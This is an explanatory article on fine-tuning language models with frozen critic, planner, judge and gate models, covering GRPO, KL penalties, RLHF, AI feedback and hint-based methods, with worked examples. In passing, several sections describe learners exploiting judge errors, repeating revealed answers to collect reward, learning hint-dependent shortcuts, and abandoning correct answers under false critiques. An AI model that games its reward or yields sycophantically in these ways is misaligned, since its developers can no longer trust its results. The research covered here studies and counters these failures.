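# Fixed critic and planner models in the fine-tuning of language models: how they steer a learner and how they fail

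## What a fixed supervisor model does during fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Developers first set these weights by pretraining the model to continue text from a very large general collection. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific body of material. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, decline harmful requests or solve mathematical problems.

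The learner (many papers call it the policy or the actor) is the model whose weights fine-tuning changes. A supervisor is any separate model that influences the learner's training. It may criticise the learner's answers, suggest how to approach a problem, mark the results or decide which examples count. A supervisor is fixed, or frozen, if its own weights stay the same while the learner trains.

For each weight of the learner, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the training objective, and then adjusts the weight slightly to improve that objective. It skips this for a frozen supervisor, which only reads an input and produces an output. This saves memory and computing time. It also keeps the standard constant, because the same input gives the same probabilities throughout training. However, the supervisor cannot learn from its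 own mistakes or adapt when the learner starts making different ones.

### Four points of intervention

A fixed model can act at four points in a training step:

- before the answer, where a planner suggests a strategy, a hint or a next step;
- after the answer, where a critic reads the learner's output and writes what is wrong with it;
- at the reward, where a judge turns the output into a score or verdict;
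- at the update, where a gate decides whether an example, a gradient or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) may change the learner.

Planners and critics change the text the learner reads, which changes its answers. Judges and gates determine how those answers affect the weights, without changing the text. One model can fill several of these roles, and some roles don't need a model. For arithmetic, a short program that compares the result with an answer key makes a good judge.

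### One problem, one training step

Suppose the training set contains this problem. A shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25 per cent and later cuts the new price by 25 per cent. What does the coat cost now? The answer is $75, because the rise brings the price to $100 and the cut takes off $25. The tempting wrong answer is $80, which comes from assuming the two changes cancel.

The planner first adds a line to the learner's prompt, such as "Work out the price after the increase before you apply the cut." The learner then writes four separate answers, which can differ because the software picks each word at random according to the learner's predicted probabilities. In this example, one answer reaches $75 and three reach $80.

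The critic finds no error in the first answer. It comments on each of the other three that the second 25 per cent applies to $100, not $80. The learner retries those three with the comments in its prompt. One new attempt reaches $75 and two repeat the error, so the software now holds two answers of $75 and two of $80.

The judge checks the four results and returns the scores 1, 1, 0, 0. A gate then keeps this group, though it might discard one whose scores are all equal or in which the judge's verdicts look unreliable. The software changes the learner's weights so that the $75 answers become more probable and the $80 answers less so. Later, another gate may test the new checkpoint on problems kept out of training and restore the old one if results have worsened. The next step uses the slightly changed learner with the same supervisors.

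Published systems arrange these steps differently. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask for revisions only when every first answer to a problem is wrong, then train on the first answers and a selection of the revisions.

### Reinforcement learning on rollouts

The simplest form of fine-tuning is supervised. Developers collect good answers, and training raises the probability that the learner assigns to each word in them. Writing good answers takes a lot of work, so developers can instead use rejection sampling, in which the learner writes several answers, a judge picks the best, and the rest are discarded. The learner then trains on the chosen answer as if a person had written it. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that the main waste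 in this method is that the learner gets no signal from the rejected answers about what to avoid.

Reinforcement learning uses the bad answers too. Each complete answer or sequence of actions that the learner samples during training is called a rollout and receives a reward. Weighting rollouts by their rewards alone would make the updates very noisy, so developers first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward that the learner would normally get. The remainder is the advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

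Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the learner's other answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method. For a group of G answers with rewards R_1 to R_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / standard deviation(R_1, …, R_G)

The coat problem gave the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct answer has the advantage (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation arrives at ±0.87, which weakens the push slightly.)

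Without the critic, the rewards would have been 1, 0, 0, 0. The correct answer would have had an advantage of about +1.73 and the three wrong ones about −0.58 each, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four answers had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the learner would have learned nothing from the problem about which answer to prefer. A planner or critic can help most in this case, because a hint or comment that leads to one correct answer creates a difference in reward that GRPO can use.

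When the judge scores only the final result, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so training also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to end in $75. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a model scores each step of the reasoning, and each word's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point onward.

GRPO also limits the size of each change. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the text's probability under the updated learner to its probability when the learner sampled it. It then clips this ratio, so that moving the probability past a set limit on one batch does not improve the training objective any further.

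Real training runs use more than four answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run that sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts, per step. Over that run, the learner's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A set of rules, not a language model, scored the answers. Developers also vary the formula. Zhang and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation because they consider it a source of bias. On the coat problem, that would give advantages of +0.5 and −0.5.

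### What the KL penalty does

A judge makes mistakes, and a learner that trains on its scores for long enough may find them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason for the usual safeguard, a penalty on moving too far from a reference model. The reference is typically a frozen copy of the learner from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

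R(x, y) − β · log( π_learner(y | x) / π_reference(y | x) )

where π stands for the probability that a model gives to the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the learner gives a word the probability 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the logarithm is about 0.69, and the reward falls by 0.69 times β. Where the two models agree, the penalty is zero.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the term two purposes. It stops the learner from settling on a single way of answering, and it keeps the learner's texts close to those the judge was trained on. The reference model carries no information about whether an answer is right. It only keeps the learner from moving far from its own behavior, and a learner can still exploit its judge within that range.

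It is unclear how much protection the anchor gives. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, though the result may depend on the settings. Practice varies accordingly. DeepSeek trained R1 with a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current learner every 400 steps. Zhang and colleagues drop the penalty altogether so that the learner can move far towards successful revisions.

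### Two meanings of "critic"

Reinforcement learning used critics long before it was applied to language models. In classical actor-critic methods, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates the value of the actor's current position, which is the reward the actor can expect from there. For a language model, the position is an unfinished answer. The critic might output 0.8 after the words "the price rises to $100" and 0.1 after "the two changes cancel". It predicts success without explaining it. Its estimates serve as the baseline for calculating the advantage, and it has to train alongside the actor because the expected reward changes as the actor improves.

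Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in much of the earlier work on language models, needs a value critic, which is typically about as large as the learner. GRPO uses the group average instead, and *DeepSeekMath* gives the memory and computation this saves as a reason. GRPO therefore has no critic in the classical sense. The critic in Critique-GRPO, a method by Zhang and colleagues, is a model that reads a finished answer and describes its errors in ordinary language, with a verdict that can also serve as the score. From here on, "critic" means this kind of model.

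### From human feedback to AI feedback

The fixed supervisor comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the early systems did not keep the supervisor fixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games from human judgement alone. No one could watch thousands of hours of play, so people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The reward model kept learning while the agent did. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

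With language models, the effort of continually retraining the reward model began to matter. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared a reward model that kept learning with one trained only on the original model's outputs. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries from the learner with the updated reward model 71 per cent of the time. On style tasks, the two worked about equally well, and the version without updates was much simpler to run. Stiennon and colleagues then collected human comparisons in large batches and ran a round of training after each batch.

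Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They worked in three steps, training GPT-3 on answers written by people, training a reward model on human rankings of outputs, and then optimising the learner against that reward model with PPO. The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The team could repeat the last two steps, but most of its comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. It also used the reward model's score to choose between checkpoints of the supervised models, an early example of a gate.

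Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) observed in *Constitutional AI* that the reward in RLHF already comes from a model trained on tens of thousands of human labels. They replaced the human labels for harmlessness with around ten written principles. In the first stage, the learner criticises and revises its own answers. In the second, a model chooses which of two answers better satisfies a principle, and these choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, are used to train the reward model. The team called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

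That work did not compare the two sources of labels directly, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, did. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF learner's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for RLHF. On helpful dialogue the figures were 63 and 64 per cent, and neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88 per cent of RLAIF's answers harmless, against 76 per cent for RLHF and 64 per cent for the baseline. The labelling model was much larger than the learner in these tests, but when the two were the same size, evaluators still preferred the learner's summaries to the baseline's 68 per cent of the time.

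Lee and colleagues also removed the separate reward model. In their direct version, an off-the-shelf language model, prompted but not trained for the task, rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Evaluators preferred the learner trained this way to the baseline on 74 per cent of summaries.

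AI feedback means critiques, preferences or scores that a model produces in place of a person. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its growth from preference labels to model judges and, more recently, to rewards based on lists of written criteria. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats it as replacing a human's probability of preferring one answer with a model's, so it remains to establish how closely the model matches people and how its bias affects the learner. Scalable oversight is a related but larger problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their overseers on most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term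 more narrowly, for weaker AI systems that supervise stronger ones. AI feedback is one proposed method, either directly or, as *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests, through critic models that help human annotators. It does not by itself solve the problem, because the overseer can be the stronger party, as when a large model labels data for a small one in the main experiments of Lee and colleagues.

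### A pattern found across many systems

Few systems contain every part of the "critic and planner" pattern. DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics with rules as the judge and no planner or critic. Zhang and colleagues use a critic and a judge but no planner. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that rely on hints. HINT adds general hand-written advice when the learner's attempts are failing, and StepHint supplies the opening steps of a teacher model's solution.

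Many recent systems also train some of their supervisors. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant that keeps updating its reward model on the learner's latest answers, with 10 per cent of older data mixed in, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough for the updated learner. Li and colleagues train the critic alongside the learner and reward it for the improvement its comments produce. An external reward model supplies the scores for both.

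## Written critiques that the learner uses to revise its answers

The learner's weights change only through a gradient, so a written critique cannot update them directly. Most methods instead add the critique to the learner's prompt and have the learner write a revised answer. Training then makes that answer more probable as a response to the original question, without the critique in the prompt.

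In the coat problem, the update raises the probability of the revised solution given only the question, so the learner becomes slightly more likely to reach $75 unaided. The words of the critique usually have no gradient of their own, but they lead the learner to write an answer it would rarely have written otherwise.

### The critique-and-revise stage of Constitutional AI

The first stage of Constitutional AI trained an assistant on answers it had critiqued and revised, using supervised fine-tuning and no rewards. Bai and colleagues gave an assistant trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The software then appends a request to identify what is harmful in the answer, and the assistant writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.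 The software next appends a request to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the assistant refuses to help and gives this reason. For training, the team kept only the user's question and the rewritten answer.

Each pair of requests expressed one of 16 principles, which the software drew at random. The software ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them written by a model. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The assistant that wrote the critiques was criticising its own answers, but its weights did not change, so it was a fixed critic.

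A preference model trained on human labels gave each successive revision a higher score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the purely helpful assistant, but more harmful than a model trained with human labels for harm.

When the team also tried skipping the critique and asking directly for a rewrite, small models produced worse revisions, but the difference was barely noticeable for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions still tended to be less harmful than its first answers. This is probably because the request for a rewrite already specifies the fault to remove. In mathematics, an instruction to remove the error doesn't show where the error is, so a critique can help more.

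### Critique-GRPO step by step

Zhang and colleagues brought critiques into reinforcement learning. For each question, Critique-GRPO works as follows:

1. The learner writes a group of answers.
2. A set of rules or a model gives each answer a critique and a score of 1 or 0.
3. If every answer is wrong, the learner revises each one with the question, the old answer and the critique in its prompt. Otherwise it skips the revisions.
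4. The same rules or model score the revisions. The software keeps a few of them, taking correct ones first.
5. The software puts the original answers and the selected revisions into one group, computes their advantages against the group's mean and updates the weights.

In the last step, the software computes the probability of a revision given the question alone, which can be very low because the learner wrote the revision with help. Critique-GRPO therefore replaces the usual probability ratio for revisions with p / (p + γ), where p is the probability that the learner now gives to a word and γ is a constant. With γ at 0.1, raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 increases this value from 0.33 to 0.50, while raising p from 0.85 to 0.90 increases it by only about 0.005. The update thus concentrates on words to which the learner still gives a low probability.

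The researchers compared three kinds of critique. The first is a statement that the solution is incorrect. The second adds the correct final answer. The third is a model's step-by-step evaluation, which ends in a verdict.

They first tried these critiques on questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, still failed on all four attempts after GRPO training. These questions made up 29 per cent of the training set. They then trained learners with each kind of critique on 4,000 mathematics problems. The averages below cover eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. The two learners started at 32.0 and 53.2 per cent.

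| Critique during training | Length in tokens | Persistent failures solved on revision | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard GRPO | – | – | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| None, GRPO without the KL penalty and two normalising terms | – | – | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| "Incorrect" | 7 | 7.1% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| "Incorrect", with the answer | 15 | 6.9% | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step evaluation | 683 | 55.4% | 47.1% | 68.3% |

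The second row is the fairer baseline, because Critique-GRPO drops the same terms. Step-by-step critiques add 4.4 points over that baseline for the first model and 3.8 for the second. Much of this lead comes from small competition sets. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, nearly two thirds of it comes from AMC 2023, where the score rose from 40 to 62.5 per cent. The critiques added little computing time (245 GPU-hours against 240), partly because the learner revises only when a whole group has failed.

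### When every rollout fails

Suppose all four rollouts on the coat problem end in $80, so that every reward and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, and software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

Now the learner uses the critic's comment to revise one answer and gets $75, which is correct. The rewards become 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5, and the revision has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2.0. Critique-GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are −0.2 and +0.8. If the revision is also wrong, all the advantages return to 0.

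A very effective critic can cause the same problem when training compares revisions only with one another. If all four revisions are correct, each gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of, again, 0. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that all N revisions get the same reward as p^N + (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a revision is correct. For four revisions and a p of 0.9, this is 66 per cent. The researchers instead subtract the mean reward of the first attempts. If four first attempts fail and all four revisions are correct, each revision then gets an advantage of +1, and the signal fades only as the learner's unaided answers improve.

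### Keeping the gain when no critic is present

Users normally want a good first answer, and no critic may be available to improve it. Whether the learner still gives better answers without a critic depends on the prompt that training pairs with the revision. A prompt containing only the question trains the learner to give the revised answer directly, while one that also includes the first attempt and the critique trains it to follow criticism.

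Song and colleagues compared the two with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the learner and a much larger Qwen3 model as the critic. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, GRPO without critiques brought first-attempt accuracy to 37 per cent. GRPO on both attempts, with the critique in the second prompt, brought it to 35 per cent, and training on the revisions as answers to the bare question brought it to 80 per cent. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the three figures were much closer, at 52.6, 52.3 and 54.8 per cent. On one puzzle, Binary Matrix, however, GRPO on both attempts did raise first-attempt accuracy, from 12.5 to 95 per cent.

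Training on these revisions introduces a bias, because the learner wrote them with the critique in its prompt. An exact correction would multiply each update by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each word. If each word is only a tenth less likely without the critique, the ratio for 200 words is below one in a billion. Song and colleagues found that training with this correction was unstable even when they clipped the ratio, so they left it out and accepted the bias.

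The learner can also train on the critique itself. In a second method, Song and colleagues added a loss for predicting the critic's comments, which raised first-attempt accuracy to 88 per cent on Knights and Knaves and 56.7 per cent on MATH500. This training also lets the learner criticise its own answers afterwards, though the benefit levels off after a few rounds. *ReLook* (2025), which trains a model to write web pages, similarly teaches it to imitate a frozen critic's feedback so that it can reflect on its own work at test time.

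### Revised answers compared with critique-conditioned predictions

Fine-tuning on a revised answer uses the critique only to produce new text. Distillation, the training of one model to match another's predictions, can use it to mark the learner's existing text word by word. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, run the learner a second time over its original answer, now with the feedback in its prompt. The advantage of each possible next word is

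A = log( π(word | question, feedback, preceding text) / π(word | question, preceding text) )

In the coat problem, the learner might give the word "$80" a probability of 0.6 when it chooses the base for the second percentage. With the comment in the prompt, this might fall to 0.1, which gives "$80" an advantage of log(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ −1.8. If "$100" rises from 0.3 to 0.8, its advantage is about +1.0. Words that the comment does not affect get an advantage near 0, whereas GRPO would penalise every word in the answer equally.

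The researchers tested this on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. The method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent. GRPO reached 41.2 per cent, and fine-tuning on successful revised answers reached 42.7 per cent but needed twice as many generated answers. The method depends on a learner that can use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

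*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the idea with a separate teacher. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes an answer and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The study found that these probabilities become unreliable after the learner makes a mistake. On problems the teacher could usually solve, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time when starting from scratch, but only 29 per cent when continuing from near the end of the learner's wrong answer. Half of its failed continuations from that point reached the same wrong answer as the learner. Yet when the researchers asked the teacher to list errors, 73 to 81 per cent of those it listed were real, even where it could rarely complete the answer correctly.

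Their method, CriticOPD, uses this difference. The teacher writes a critique listing the errors in a wrong answer, and the learner, given the critique in its prompt, rewrites everything after the last error. The teacher is also given the critique when it marks each word of the rewrite, but training updates the learner without it. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.7 per cent over six mathematics benchmarks with CriticOPD, compared with 50.1 per cent with ordinary on-policy distillation. In a separate run, withholding the critique from the teacher during marking lowered the score by 1.2 points.

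When the study also re-ran Critique-GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 34.1 to 31.9 per cent, whereas plain GRPO raised it to 45.4. A larger learner from the OLMo-3 family gained less than a point with Critique-GRPO. The original results may therefore depend heavily on the learner and the settings. The re-run does not refute them, because it used a different critic and much smaller Qwen3 learners than Zhang and colleagues did.

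### Agents that train with a critic

When an agent's task takes many actions, one early mistake can spoil the rest, so a critic can be useful at every step. In *CarePilot*, Ghosh, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate medical software, such as image viewers and patient-record systems, from screenshots. Qwen2.5-VL-7B serves as both actor and critic. The actor proposes an action, such as a click or a line of text, and the critic compares it with a recorded correct sequence. If the action is wrong, the critic comments on the last action, the recent steps and the whole attempt, and these comments go into the agent's memory.

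The researchers then fine-tuned the actor on successful sequences only, with the critic's corrected actions as targets, and dropped the critic at inference. The actor completed 48.9 per cent of the test tasks with every action correct. GPT-5 completed 36.2 per cent without task-specific training, and the original Qwen model completed 1.8 per cent. An actor with the same software tools but no critic completed 12.5 per cent. An agent can therefore keep its gains once the critic is gone. It is unclear from these results how much the comments contributed, because the critic also passed on correct actions from the recordings. The main results do not include the natural comparison, an actor fine-tuned directly on those recordings.

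*The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, called critique-guided improvement (CGI). It trains the critic to write specific assessments and revisions, and trains the actor to use them. The combination beat existing methods in three interactive environments, and a small trained critic gave better feedback than GPT-4. Because the actor learns partly to follow advice, some of its skill is less useful if the critic is later removed.

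### Correct critiques and usable critiques

A fluent critique can be wrong. If it leads the learner to a wrong answer, the revision scores 0, but the reward doesn't reveal the error if the revision is correct anyway. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which concerns critics less capable than the learner, therefore keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique itself is relevant and useful as guidance.

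A false critique can also lead the learner to abandon a correct answer. *ReCrit* (2026) calls this outcome sycophancy and rewards it differently from correcting a wrong answer, keeping a correct one, or staying wrong. Critique-GRPO largely avoids this problem because the learner revises only when all its answers are wrong.

A critique can be correct and still not help the learner improve its answer. "Your two percentages have different bases" is true of the coat problem, but a learner that cannot work out what follows from it will repeat its mistake. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separately measures a critic's discriminability, which is how accurately it tells right answers from wrong ones, and its helpfulness, which is how well its comments lead to better answers. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly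 distinguishes accurate judgements from actionable suggestions.

Xi and colleagues held the actor fixed and trained the critic, and found a conflict between giving accurate verdicts and giving helpful comments. When they rewarded the critic for correct revisions, it became too conservative and encouraged the actor to keep its answers, including wrong ones. When they gave a reward of 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one, the critic became too aggressive and led the actor to change correct answers to wrong ones. They solved this by first training the critic to give accurate verdicts, then rewarding helpful comments while still rewarding accurate verdicts.

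A more detailed critique may be harder for the learner to use. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened their step-by-step critiques from about 680 to 2,080 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score fell from 47.1 to 46.0 per cent. They suspect the learner had more trouble finding the important information.

Many critics also depend on the reference answer. CriticOPD gives it to the critic so that the critic can find errors in answers to problems it cannot solve. This limits the method to tasks with an answer key or a substitute, such as tests for code. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) reports that critics sometimes kept their own mistaken understanding even after seeing the correct answer. Requiring them to explain, in a fixed format, why that answer was valid reduced the problem.

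### Separating the critique from the reward and the answer key

A learner that revises its work gets a second attempt, usually learns that its first answer was wrong, and sometimes sees the correct answer. Any of these could improve its results even if the critique is useless. Li and colleagues tested whether the second attempt alone explained the improvement by comparing revisions that followed a critique with fresh answers that used the same amount of generated text. The revisions raised reward more on both datasets and at every stage of training, although the critic was being trained rather than held fixed.

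Experiments with Critique-GRPO help isolate the effect of the verdict. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the full method beat standard GRPO by 5.9 points. A critique consisting only of the word "incorrect" produced 3.4 of those points, and the step-by-step explanation accounts for the other 2.5. For Qwen3-8B, the explanation accounts for 2.2 of 4.5 points. How the update treats the revisions also matters. When Zhang and colleagues added their changes one at a time, training on one randomly chosen critique-guided revision added 0.6 points, selecting better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unfamiliar words added 3.1.

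CriticOPD provides the clearest test of showing the learner the reference answer. In one set of runs, the full method scored 54.6 per cent. Removing the reference answer from the learner's feedback lowered the score to 53.7 per cent. Keeping the answer but removing the critique lowered it to 48.7 per cent, below the 50.2 per cent from ordinary distillation, probably because the learner practised stating the given answer without a sound derivation.

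A generic instruction to check the work and redo it reached 53.1 per cent, 0.6 points below the specific critique without the answer. This gap is close to the variation between runs. However, the critic still chose where the learner started rewriting its solution, so the generic version removed only the critic's explanation and kept its judgement about where the last error was.

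## Plans and hints given before the learner answers

A critic comments on an answer the learner has already given, while a planner acts earlier, either by adding a hint or strategy to the learner's prompt or by choosing the settings for a whole training run. On a single problem, a hint helps most when every rollout fails, because one correct answer then restores the training signal. But the learner will later face problems without hints, so training has to teach it to answer the question without the hint too.

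### Scaf-GRPO, from a concept to a concrete step

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, had DeepSeek-R1 write hints for every training problem before training began. R1 saw the problem and its full worked solution, and wrote three kinds of hint. For the coat problem they might read:

- a knowledge hint, which names the concept: "A percentage change applies to the current price";
- a planning hint, which outlines a strategy: "Find the price after the increase, then take the cut from that price";
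- a solution hint, which gives a concrete step: "The increase brings the price to 80 × 1.25 = $100".

Each kind has four items. The software reveals them one at a time and keeps the earlier ones in the prompt.

For the first 15 per cent of training steps, the learner gets no hints, because many early failures come from an unfamiliar answer format or similar slips that it soon stops making. After that, whenever all eight rollouts on a problem fail, the software adds the first knowledge hint to the prompt and samples one new answer. If the answer is wrong, the software tries the next hint, going through the knowledge hints, then the planning hints, then the solution hints, until an answer is correct. If all 12 attempts fail, the group stays unchanged and the learner learns nothing from the problem.

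The correct hinted answer replaces a randomly chosen failed rollout. The group now has one reward of 1 and seven of 0, so the hinted answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Scaf-GRPO keeps the hint in the prompt for both probabilities in GRPO's ratio for the hinted answer. The update therefore makes the answer more probable when the hint is in the prompt, and affects the learner's response to the bare question only indirectly.

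Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9 per cent over seven mathematics benchmarks with this method, against 45.2 per cent with plain GRPO. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either adds almost half a point to the average. The average was 48.4 per cent with only solution hints and 48.0 per cent with only the other hints. Starting with vague hints therefore seems to help, as long as a concrete one is available as a last resort.

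Part of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than from the hints. When all eight rollouts on a problem fail, Scaf-GRPO gives the learner up to 12 more attempts. Even if the hints were useless, a learner that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would have a 46 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 12 attempts. The comparison with plain GRPO does not control for these extra attempts.

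### Who writes the hint and what the writer sees

Scaf-GRPO needs a strong outside model and a worked solution for every problem. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces HINT, which also uses a strong outside model but needs only the final answer to each problem. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads the question and the answer, works out what a student would most likely miss, and states it in one sentence, ideally of fewer than 20 words. When every attempt in a group fails, the learner writes a new group with this hint in its prompt. The researchers kept only training problems that Qwen had solved in all four attempts, so their results don't cover problems that are too hard for the model writing the hints.

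*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents NuRL, a method that can produce hints without an outside model. Before any hints are used, the learner reads each question with its correct answer, explains why the answer is right, and condenses the explanation into a general hint that does not reveal the answer. The planner is in effect an earlier, frozen copy of the learner that has seen the answer key. The learner trains with plain GRPO until it stops improving. After that, whenever all eight rollouts for a question fail, the learner makes eight new attempts, seven with the hint and one without. The unhinted attempt makes it less likely that all eight succeed, which would again leave no training signal.

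| Method | Hint writer | What the writer sees | Learner | Plain GRPO | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaf-GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 | Worked solution | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| HINT | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Final answer | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9% | 42.9% |
| NuRL | The learner | Final answer | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| NuRL | OpenAI's o4-mini | Final answer | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.9% | 39.3% |

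Each method was tested on its own set of benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a row, or between the two NuRL rows. HINT's row compares it with GRPO. The 14.5-point gain that Wang and colleagues emphasise is measured against the untrained model, and most of it comes from reinforcement learning without hints.

The NuRL rows are the cleanest test of who should write the hint, because only the writer differs. Hints from o4-mini beat the learner's own by 0.6 to 1.8 points on all three learners that Chen and colleagues tried. The learner's own hints still beat plain GRPO, even though GRPO sampled 16 answers to every question and NuRL sampled a second set of eight only when the first set failed. The choice of outside model also matters. When the Scaf-GRPO team replaced DeepSeek-R1's hints with ones from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the average fell from 50.9 to 49.0 per cent.

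Learners are less accurate when hints reveal too much. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with general hints, followed by the opening steps of a solution, full explanations and the bare answer. Learners that received the answer often repeated it, which earned the reward during training but was useless afterwards.

The timing of hints also matters. On MATH500, the Llama learner scored 56.9 per cent with plain GRPO, which gives no hints, and 58.0 with NuRL. Making hints available from the start of training lowered NuRL's score to 56.1. Giving a hint on every problem, whether or not the learner had failed it, lowered the score to 53.1, well below plain GRPO. Dropping the initial hint-free period from Scaf-GRPO lowered its score to 46.2 per cent and removed most of its advantage.

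### Training with a hint and testing without one

The learner samples a hinted answer from its predictions given the question and the hint, but users will rely on its predictions given the question alone. The training software must specify which of these two distributions to update and how to treat the difference between them.

The simplest option is to leave the hint in the prompt for the update, as Scaf-GRPO does. The ratio for each word is then

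π_new(word | question, hint, preceding text) / π_old(word | question, hint, preceding text)

It starts at 1, which keeps training stable. But the objective is now success with a hint, and the developers have to hope that the improvement transfers to questions without one. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it cannot. Suppose a learner can use either a sound method, which works 40 per cent of the time with or without the hint, or a shortcut that exploits the hint, which always works with it and never without. Training with the hint favours the shortcut, so the learner scores zero when the hint is removed.

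Their own method treats the hint as absent and corrects for the mismatch. It changes the numerator:

π_new(word | question, preceding text) / π_old(word | question, hint, preceding text)

In the coat problem, the learner might give "$100" a probability of 0.8 with the hint and 0.2 without it. The ratio starts at 0.25, so a success that the learner owes to the hint reinforces this word only a quarter as strongly. Suppose the learner instead writes "$80" despite the hint, and the answer fails. If "$80" had a probability of 0.1 with the hint and 0.6 without it, the ratio is 6 and the penalty is six times as strong.

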